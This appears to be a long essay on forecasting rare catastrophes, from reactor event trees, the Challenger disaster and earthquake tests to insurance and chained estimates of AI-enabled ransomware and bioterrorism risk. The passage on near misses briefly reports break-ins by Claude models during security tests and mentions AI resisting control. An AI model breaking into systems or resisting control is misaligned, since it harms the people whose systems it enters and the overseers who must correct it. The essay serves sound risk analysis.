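The NRC prefers the plant studies because the worldwide figures lump modern American reactors together with Chernobyl and ignore what plants changed after each accident. That preference is reasonable for decisions about a particular plant, such as which pump to replace. The worldwide figures are still a useful check on estimates of overall risk, because the error ranges in plant studies usually cover only uncertainty in the inputs, not mistakes in the model or accidents that nobody has imagined. The American record, with one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, is too short to show which estimate is right. Even if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time.

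Event trees work for reactors because a pump in one plant is much like a pump in another, even where the plants differ. To use the method for AI, forecasters need steps whose failure rates have been measured elsewhere and stay the same in the new system. A bank's fraud check may be such a step, but a new model's choice of action probably isn't. Common-cause failures are also likely, because a company may use the same model to do a task and check the result.

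### One in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that NASA's managers, who did without such calculations, put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, or about one every 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

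NASA's managers had a usable base rate for rocket failures and rejected it. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might lower the rate to slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crew. They treated a requirement for crewed vehicles as if it were an estimate, saying that "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

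Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the program. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the two accidents had revealed its main causes. Hamlin's figure for the first flight, as reproduced by Benjamin and colleagues, was 1 in 12. At that rate, NASA had about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss, so those successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

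Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the *Challenger* accident, the true risk was about five times what a detailed study would have found at the time. Hindsight may exaggerate the gap, because analysts now know which faults were fatal. But the factor for reactors is similar, and the researchers use such records to suggest how much to add to a calculated risk.

| New system | Suggested addition | A calculated 1 in 1,000 becomes |
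|---|---|---|
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety before cost | About 1 times the calculated risk | 1 in 500 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 times | 1 in 200 |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety clearly second | Up to 9 times | 1 in 100 |

Frontier AI seems closer to the lower rows than to the first. But the factors come mostly from rockets, and they can only correct a calculation that is right about the risks it covers. For the launchers in the data, the total risk halved about every 40 flights because engineers fixed each fault after it appeared. AI developers can also fix faults this way, but a more capable model may introduce new faults before developers have found the old ones.

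### When the calculation may be wrong

A factor of five or ten is modest compared with the possible error in a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The second term alone is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same allowance for error matters much less when the stated risk is larger.

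| Stated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500,000 | 2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State, which put the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Two researchers found a flaw in it after the collider had run for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though people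 could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Correcting for this gave an even lower estimate of the risk, below one in a trillion.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well imply such a number, but nobody can be that sure they have applied it correctly.

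When the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher, so a flawed argument is more of a concern for understating the risk than for overstating it. A more serious problem with the formula is that the chance of disaster if the argument fails is usually a guess. If it is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer in the example becomes 1 in 10,000. The formula can therefore show that a tiny figure lacks support, but it may not provide a reliable replacement.

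A second safety argument can reduce the doubt, but it helps less if both arguments can fail together, as generators can. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws are shared because both arguments rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000.

This matters most for people who consider an AI catastrophe almost impossible. A forecast of 0.005% needs an argument whose chance of being wrong, multiplied by the risk if it is wrong, is well below 0.005%. Allowing for a wrong argument barely changes a forecast of 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, in reply to the worry that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost anything.

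### Learning from near misses

Analysts can also use event trees to estimate how likely a near miss was to become a disaster. These near misses, called precursors, are smaller events that completed some of the steps toward a disaster. In 1978 the committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study recommended analyzing precursors, and after the accident at Three Mile Island the NRC set up a program to do so.

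The NRC's analysts take a real event, mark the parts that failed in a model of the plant, and calculate the chance that the remaining steps to core damage would have followed. Suppose the invented plant loses outside power and one generator fails, but the other works. Including causes that could disable both generators, the second had about a 12% chance of failing too, and the operators then had a 10% chance of not restoring cooling in time. The event therefore had about a 1.2% chance of damaging the core. Ten such events in 5,000 reactor-years would give an estimated accident rate from this path of 10 × 0.012 / 5,000, or about 1 in 42,000 per reactor-year, even though no core was damaged.

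NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. At 1 in 1,000, a precursor counts as "significant" and is reported to Congress. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), the NRC screened 165 event reports from 2024, analyzed 24 and identified ten precursors, including one from an inspection. In one of the ten, a reactor in Texas lost outside power, and the chance of core damage was 4 in a million.

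Over the ten years to 2024, the program identified 74 precursors. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count of near misses would give each of those two the same weight as any of the other 72, and AI incident counts likewise weight every incident equally.

The method works only if someone recognizes the event as a step toward disaster. On several flights before *Challenger*, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam of a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

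Feynman made better use of partial failures when he estimated the reliability of the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, with only three failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A flight takes about 500 seconds, so the chance is about 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

Since 1976, NASA has run a large voluntary system that collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The reports reveal hazards that would otherwise stay hidden, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them. To estimate a rate, analysts need an automatic record such as radar tracks. If radar shows 50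 dangerously close approaches in 10 million flights, and one such approach in 100 ends in a collision, the expected rate is one collision in 20 million flights.

AI developers have seen events that could be precursors, such as the break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's security tests. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from these events, forecasters would need consistent reporting of partial failures and an agreed list of the steps that would still have to happen, both of which reactor analysts have. People don't agree on which steps would lead from a break-in by an AI model to a catastrophe, let alone how likely each one is.

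### Many places instead of many years

Testing a forecast of a once-in-a-century earthquake in one place takes too long, but seismologists can test the same method in many places. If 50 regions each have a magnitude 7 earthquake once a century on average, there should be about five across all the regions in the next ten years.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group, tests earthquake forecasts against what later happens. Researchers submit their forecasts or computer programs before the test period begins, so they can't adjust a method after seeing the results. In a typical test, each forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes in every cell of a map. The organizers then score the forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened.

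Suppose one forecaster expects 0.1 earthquakes in a cell and another expects 0.01. If an earthquake occurs there, the first gains 2.2 points on the second. The second gains only 0.09 points for each cell that stays quiet, so they would need about 25 quiet cells to make up for one missed earthquake. This score separates forecasts of rare events much better than the Brier score.

The first large competition of this kind covered California and its surroundings from 2006 to 2010. The map had 7,682 cells, and 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred in 22 of them. That was enough to compare the forecasts, but 17 of the 31 belonged to a single sequence around a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Mexico in April 2010, so the test provided much less independent evidence than 31 unrelated earthquakes would have. Most of the earthquakes were also moderate, and a method that forecasts the locations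 of moderate earthquakes well may still be wrong about the largest ones. Seismologists often estimate the frequency of the largest earthquakes by extrapolating from smaller ones with the Gutenberg–Richter law.

Forecasters of AI harm could copy the design by registering, before the year begins, the probability that AI will shut down each of 1,000 hospitals for a day, rather than asking whether this will ever happen to any hospital. This would work if the hospitals' failures were mostly independent. If they all rely on the same model, one faulty update could cause hundreds of failures at once, and the test would provide little more evidence than a single case. For a catastrophe that affects everyone, forecasters would have only one region to observe.

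### Weighting the experts

Sometimes decision makers have neither a tree nor a set of similar places to work from and have to rely on experts. When a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995, scientists had to advise the authorities on which areas were safe. They used the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, which weights experts' judgments by their measured performance instead of their reputation.

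Each expert first answers a set of questions whose true values the organizers know but the expert doesn't. For each question the expert gives a range, for example a 5% point, a median and a 95% point. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 45% in each half of it, and 5% above. The method calculates

D = 2 × J × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where J is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each interval and p is the share that should have. The larger D is, the further the expert was from good calibration. A standard statistical table (chi-squared) converts D into a calibration score, the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck.

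For example, two experts might each answer 20 questions. The true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the first expert's four intervals, exactly as they should, so the calibration score is 1. For the second expert they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of them lie outside ranges that should contain 90%. D is 20.4 and the score is about 0.00014. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by another that rewards narrow ranges. Even if the second expert's score for narrow ranges is three times the first's, the first expert's weight is more than 2,000 times as large. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

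In 2017, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke used data from 33 expert studies to test the usual objection to weighting experts by their performance on test questions, which is that the weights may not work on new questions. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and informativeness, because they gave narrower ranges. Equal weights were better on calibration alone. Cooke was testing his own method, and the held-out questions resembled those used to set the weights more closely than a real disaster might.

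*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to 22 models that forecast weekly deaths four weeks ahead in 2021, scoring each model as if it were an expert. Sixteen of the 22 had calibration scores below 0.05, mostly because their ranges were too narrow. A baseline that assumed no change had the third-best combined score. The study then compared three ways of combining the models by counting the states, out of 49, in which the combined forecast failed the calibration test. Chance alone would cause two or three failures.

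| Combination | States where calibration failed |
|---|---|
| Cooke's weights | 0 of 49 |
| CDC's ensemble (median of the models) | 12 of 49 |
| Average of the models with equal weights | Nearly three-quarters |

The result makes Cooke's weights look better than they should, because Colonna and colleagues appear to have set them using the same weeks they used for scoring. The CDC ensemble also gave narrower ranges and had the better median score on the combined measure. When CDC's influenza forecasters weighted models by their recent accuracy and tested them on later weeks, the weighting did not consistently help.

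To use the method for AI, organizers would need questions with known answers that require the same judgement as forecasting the disaster itself. Volcanologists, for example, can be asked about past eruptions. An AI expert who estimates last year's fraud losses well has shown some skill at judging uncertainty, but that skill may not carry over to judging whether an AI system would resist control.

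### What insurers do without a loss history

Insurers have to set a price even when they have few past claims to go on. For a familiar risk, they multiply the expected number of claims by the average cost of a claim, then add expenses and a charge for the capital they must hold in case of a bad year. When there is little history, they rely more on expert judgement and on limiting what they might have to pay.

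*Covid-19* (Richter and Wilson, 2020) describes how insurers deal with cyberattacks. Past losses are few, attackers keep changing their methods, and malicious software can hit customers around the world at once. Cautious insurers therefore define exactly what a policy covers, cap the payment, and pass part of the largest losses to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. They also rewrite older policies to remove "silent cyber", cover for cyberattacks that a policy includes only because nobody thought to exclude it.

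Losses that happen together are harder to insure than independent losses with the same base rate. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million, and each has a 1% chance of a claim this year. The expected cost is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the cost will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the policies depend on one piece of software that has a 1% chance of failing, the expected cost is still $10 million, but once in 100 years the insurer owes $1 billion.

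Insurers supplement their models with stress tests, which estimate the losses from a given disaster without requiring a probability for it. Before 2020, many had scenarios based on the 1918 influenza and the 2002 SARS epidemic. According to Richter and Wilson, these scenarios were roughly right in predicting that the largest losses would come from financial markets and that life insurance claims would be relatively small. They missed the scale of claims from closed businesses, partly because it was unclear whether policies covered lockdowns. Eight US states considered laws that would have made insurers pay despite exclusions in their policies. An insurer's loss estimate can therefore be wrong because the insurer misjudged how courts and politicians would treat its contracts.

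Insurers have begun to treat AI much as they treated cyberattacks. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability for AI, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Verisk, which supplies standard liability wording to many American insurers, added optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer may exclude AI only because it can't estimate the losses, or because it fears that one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, so an exclusion is not a forecast that losses will be high.

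Other companies sell the cover that these clauses remove. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI system performs much worse than it did at the start, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. An insurer can price this without a history of claims because it can test the system before selling the policy.

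As the AI insurance market grows, premiums may become a source of base rates for ordinary AI failures, but they cover more than expected claims. An insurer charging $30,000 for $1 million of cover could be assuming only a 1% chance of a full claim, with the other $20,000 going to expenses, capital and a margin for uncertainty. Policies also cap the payment, so premiums would be little help in estimating the chance of losses above the cap, including those from a catastrophe.

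## Can a forecast of AI harm be built from steps that have known rates?

A harm that has never happened may consist of steps that have. To forecast an attack in which criminals or terrorists use AI, a forecaster can estimate how many people would attempt it, how often each would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage a success would do, then multiply the four numbers:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

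The formula works much like an event tree for a reactor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes this approach for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Forecasters use base rates for the steps that have them and ask experts to estimate the rest. Records exist for several of the steps in a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, but for few of the steps in a biological attack.

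### Ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). One covers gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies. In its baseline, criminals get little or no help from AI.

| Step | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | Counts of ransomware groups, narrowed by assumed shares |
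| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | Staff time and past attacks |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Industry reports on each stage of an attack |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | Surveys of victims |

The product is about $102 million a year. Some of these inputs are less certain than they look, including the figure of ten gangs. The researchers started with 700 criminal teams that use other people's ransomware. They assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. Other plausible shares gave between 1 and 40 gangs.

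Murray and colleagues could compare part of the result with a recorded total. Their figures imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransom, or $210,000 per member. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned that much, ransoms would total about $600 million, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't test the estimate of ten gangs, which cancels out of the calculation. The comparison also leaves out the cost of recovery, which makes up most of the $0.8 million.

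Criminal records don't show how much AI helps, so Murray and colleagues asked experts how each step would change if AI could solve particular security problems. Nine experts did this for the ransomware model. For the other eight models, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. When they tried both methods on ransomware, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' 90% range for harm from this type of attack, with the best AI of late 2025, was $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

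### A biological attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organization GovAI, estimates the chance that one person, or a group of up to five, will deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Nobody has done this. The report multiplies six factors: the number of people with the necessary education and money, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

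Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The arrows in the table show what changes if AI raises the graduates' laboratory success rate by 10 percentage points and helps them with planning. The last row is the product of the four rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
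|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.60% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

The yearly chance of an attack by anyone is therefore about 0.8% at baseline and 5.7% with AI. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His own figures, from a simulation that draws each input from a range, are 0.15% and 1.0%. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to about 13% with AI.

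Some of the inputs have good records. US statistics on degrees and household wealth support the estimate of the number of people, although extending them to the world takes some guesswork. The estimate of deaths draws on the severity of natural epidemics. To estimate the chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, Righetti looked at several kinds of difficult crime. In a database of attempts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents obtained them (21%). Of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, 2 at least injured their target (6%). In a study of 23 major heists, 18 succeeded (78%). The rate for this single step therefore depends on which kind of crime is chosen as the reference class.

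The share of people who would try is the weakest input. Righetti found about two past cases in which someone with a science degree might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available, which gives a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. A comparison with assassination plots gives 0.1, and his estimate of 0.03 is close to the geometric mean of the two. Public records omit plots that the police stopped quietly, and past rates may not hold because terrorists tend to copy one another.

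Much of the increase in the AI scenario comes from assumptions that a laboratory trial with graduates would not test. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, from 1% to 11%, the yearly chance of an epidemic increases from 0.16% to 0.47%. Raising the other two groups' success rates as well brings it to 0.69%. The remaining increase, to 1.1%, comes from assuming that more people will try once an attack becomes easier, which is plausible but which no test of an AI model can measure.

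The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures, an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. The full report lists these as the median estimates of 11 reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters. Neither version is marked as replacing the other, but the full report is the better guide to Righetti's own view because it shows the calculation. The reviewers' agreement supports his view only modestly, because they read a draft of his reasoning before making their estimates.

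### Asking for the total directly

Experts can also skip the steps and estimate the final probability, with and without a given AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

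The experts also thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's formal write-up, reports that the median respondent expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. The researchers then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. AI could probably also do a second thing on their list, which was to give strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

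The experts' forecast should not necessarily be 1.5% now. Someone who expects AI to pass a test after 2030 may assume that a model able to pass it will also be very capable in other ways. If a model passes early, they could conclude that the danger has come sooner, or that the test was easier than it seemed. A later survey by the same institute suggests that forecasters didn't simply move to the higher figure. After o3's result, a different group of experts and superforecasters still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event in 2028.

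Righetti used the earlier survey to estimate several of his steps, so his figures are not independent of the survey's. They also describe different events. His threshold is 10,000 deaths instead of the survey's 100,000, but he excludes accidents, states and larger groups.

### The step that researchers tested

The later survey accompanied a trial of one step. A nonprofit called Active Site recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It supplied the materials but little instruction. Some participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the AI models of mid-2025, including some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters beforehand how many participants would complete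 all three main tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. The virologists knew the most about the work, yet their forecasts were furthest from the result. The survey included only 17 virologists, so this is weak evidence about virologists in general.

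The percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. A 27% success rate would have produced about 21 successes, so the result clearly contradicts the median forecast. It is much less informative about small effects, because with so few successes the data are consistent with AI having more than doubled the success rate or cut it by more than half.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change is reasonable, because the trial measured what novices can do in a laboratory someone else has equipped. It didn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they could escape detection, or whether an outbreak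 would spread. It also didn't test experts, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate was then 0.7%, roughly double, even though the success rate was five times as high. In Righetti's model, the total risk likewise doubles if laboratory success becomes five times as common among everyone except the PhDs and nothing else changes. The forecasters' estimates are therefore consistent with one explicit model, though both could be wrong about the other steps.

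The trial's result is a base rate for novices using mid-2025 models, and developers have released much more capable models since. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Researchers can check those forecasts by running the trial again, without waiting for an attack.

### How errors multiply

If a forecaster estimates each of five steps at half its true probability, the forecast is too low by a factor of 32 (2⁵). For example, if each step has a true probability of 20% and the forecaster says 10%, no single estimate looks unreasonable, but the forecast is 1 in 100,000 when the true probability is about 1 in 3,000.

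Independent errors partly cancel. If each of the five estimates is equally likely to be double or half the true value, the final estimate is off by a factor of 2 in 62.5% of cases, a factor of 8 in 31.25% and a factor of 32 in 6.25%. But errors often have a common cause. Someone who overrates the skill of novices will probably do so at every step that requires skill. The forecasters in the laboratory trial overestimated both groups.

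Good base rates for some of the steps reduce the forecast's possible error. If a forecaster knows the rates for three of the five steps to within 10% and the other two to within a factor of two, the worst possible error is a factor of about 5, compared with 32 if all five are known only to within a factor of two. This is the main reason to look for records before asking experts. It is also a reason to study the least certain steps next, since halving the uncertainty in a well-measured step barely improves the forecast.

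Comparisons can be more reliable than the totals. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20%, both with and without AI. If the true figure is 5%, both totals are four times too high, but AI still raises the risk about sevenfold. However, a government weighing the cost of a safeguard needs the absolute increase, which would also be four times too high.

Wide ranges create another problem because the median can differ greatly from the mean. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is the median of his simulated results. If those results follow a log-normal distribution, which fits the range he gives, the mean is about 0.35%. Anyone who has to state a single probability should use the mean, as with rival reference classes. A few pessimistic combinations of inputs therefore contribute much of the total risk, and those combinations are the hardest to judge.

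### Steps that depend on each other

As in an event tree, each probability has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose an attack has four steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each step, and the other half have a 10% chance. If each step is measured separately across all attackers, the average success rate is 50%, and multiplying the four rates gives about 6%. In fact about 33% of attacks would succeed, because nearly everyone who passes the first step is skilled and will probably pass the rest.

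Righetti addresses this problem when he estimates how many people could overcome the practical obstacles. He puts the figure at about 20% for novices in general, but anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is likely to be unusually able or determined. His text therefore raises the figure for graduates to 50%, while the table behind his calculation uses 26%. With 50%, the yearly risk in the AI scenario would be about 1.8% instead of 1.1%. Because he published every step, readers can find and correct an inconsistency like this, which they couldn't do with a single overall guess.

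Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance of success at each stage, given success at the previous one. This accounts for part of the dependence between stages, but their model treats every stage as either a success or a failure. For example, a burglar who gets in but sets off an alarm has passed the first stage, but is less likely to pass the next than one who gets in unnoticed.

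### Missing paths and long chains

Like an event tree, a chain covers only the paths its makers include. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, and says his result may be best seen as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. Murray and colleagues say that their nine models can't be used to estimate the change in total cyber risk. Their method also has trouble with new kinds of attack, because the baseline for a kind of attack that nobody carries out today is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any amount of help from AI.

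The forecast also depends on how many ways there are to complete each step. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19% (10% + 10%, minus the 1% chance that both work). With five such steps, the chance of completing them all is about 1 in 4,000, but a forecaster who considers only one way at each step gets 1 in 100,000.

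Critics argue that long chains of steps push probabilities too low even when no path to harm is missing. People are reluctant to say that a step is almost certain, so each added step tends to lower the result. A forecaster might give one stage of an attack an 80% chance. If they split it into four parts and give each 85%, the stage's probability falls to 52%. To keep it at 80%, they would have to give each part almost 95%. The error grows if they treat the parts as independent, because they then don't raise the probability of later parts to reflect the success of earlier ones.

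Listing many separate routes to a disaster can cause the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. Someone who names 20 independent routes and gives each a 1% chance, because 1% feels like a minimum, gets a total of 18%. Hickman's two breakdowns of an AI catastrophe gave estimates that differed almost tenfold, which shows how much the choice of steps can affect the result.

One safeguard is to estimate the total directly as well, and to look for the cause if the two answers differ. Righetti's reviewers could do something similar by giving a different final figure after the model had multiplied their estimates, and several did. A recorded total is a better check, and the ransomware model had one, at least for ransoms. The recorded total for deliberate epidemics is zero, as expected under Righetti's model. At 0.15% a year, the chance of 50 years without one is 93%, but even at 1% a year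 it would be about 60%.

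## How can forecasters be tested when the answer comes late or never?

Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic would favor a forecast of 0.15% a year over a forecast of 1% by only about 1.5 to 1. Waiting is also a poor way to test forecasts of AI catastrophe, which often run to 2050 or 2100. Researchers have therefore tried scoring the same forecasters on questions that resolve soon, paying them to predict each other's answers, and looking for near-term events that would change a forecaster's mind about a distant risk.

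### How many questions does it take?

Suppose two forecasters assess the same series of rare events. One gives each event a 1% chance, the other gives each 0.1%, and one of them is right. The logarithmic score that seismologists use suits this comparison because the difference between the forecasters' total scores shows how much more probable the results were under one set of forecasts than the other. For the results to favor one forecaster by 20 to 1, the totals must differ by ln 20, or about 3.0 points.

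Relative to a forecaster who says 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% gains ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 points for each event that happens and loses ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905 points for each event that doesn't.

| Correct forecast | Expected lead per question | Questions needed for 20 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141 | About 210 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.0067 | About 445 |

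Luck can easily upset these averages. If 1% is right, there is a 12% chance that none of the first 210 events happens, and the record would then favor the forecaster who said 0.1% by about 7 to 1. The events also have to be independent. If ten suitable questions resolved each year, the test would take 21 years if 1% is right and 44 if 0.1% is right. An AI catastrophe by 2100 is a single question, and if none happens, that will favor 0.1% over 1% by only 1.01 to 1.

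With the Brier score, the better forecaster's expected advantage is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 per question. Over 445 questions, that adds up to 0.036. A forecaster who says 55% instead of 50% on one ordinary question gains or loses about 0.05, so luck on that question can outweigh the expected advantage from all 445.

The choice of score matters less if every question concerns a rare event. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% across 10,000 map cells. The Brier and logarithmic scores both favored the higher forecast if more than 12 cells had an earthquake and the lower one if fewer than two did. This test is stricter than the 20-to-1 standard because it allows for both forecasts being wrong. If the higher forecast were right, about ten cells would have an earthquake on average, and the test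 would be inconclusive almost four times in five.

Mixing rare events with ordinary questions can also hide who is good at forecasting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only knows the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125. Another who only knows the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the rest, scoring 0.15 on them, averages about 0.10 and looks better. An organizer who wants to find people with good judgment about disasters should therefore score the rare events separately.

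The Brier score also penalizes a forecast of zero only mildly. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than one of 25%, because it is closer in absolute terms. The Brier score is still proper, meaning that the true probability has the best expected score, so *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding that the score can't be trusted to pick the better forecast. But absolute distance is the wrong measure when a mistaken forecast of 0% could leave people unprepared for a disaster. The logarithmic score gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the event happens.

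The logarithmic score is sensitive to wrongly resolved questions, which are likely when people disagree about whether AI caused a harm. Suppose the true chance of each event is 0.1%, but the organizers wrongly record a yes for 1% of the events that didn't happen. About 1.1% of the questions then resolve as yes, and a forecaster who said 1% scores better than one who correctly said 0.1%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* similarly notes that constant errors of this kind can reward forecasters for avoiding very low probabilities even when those are correct.

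### Does short-run skill carry over?

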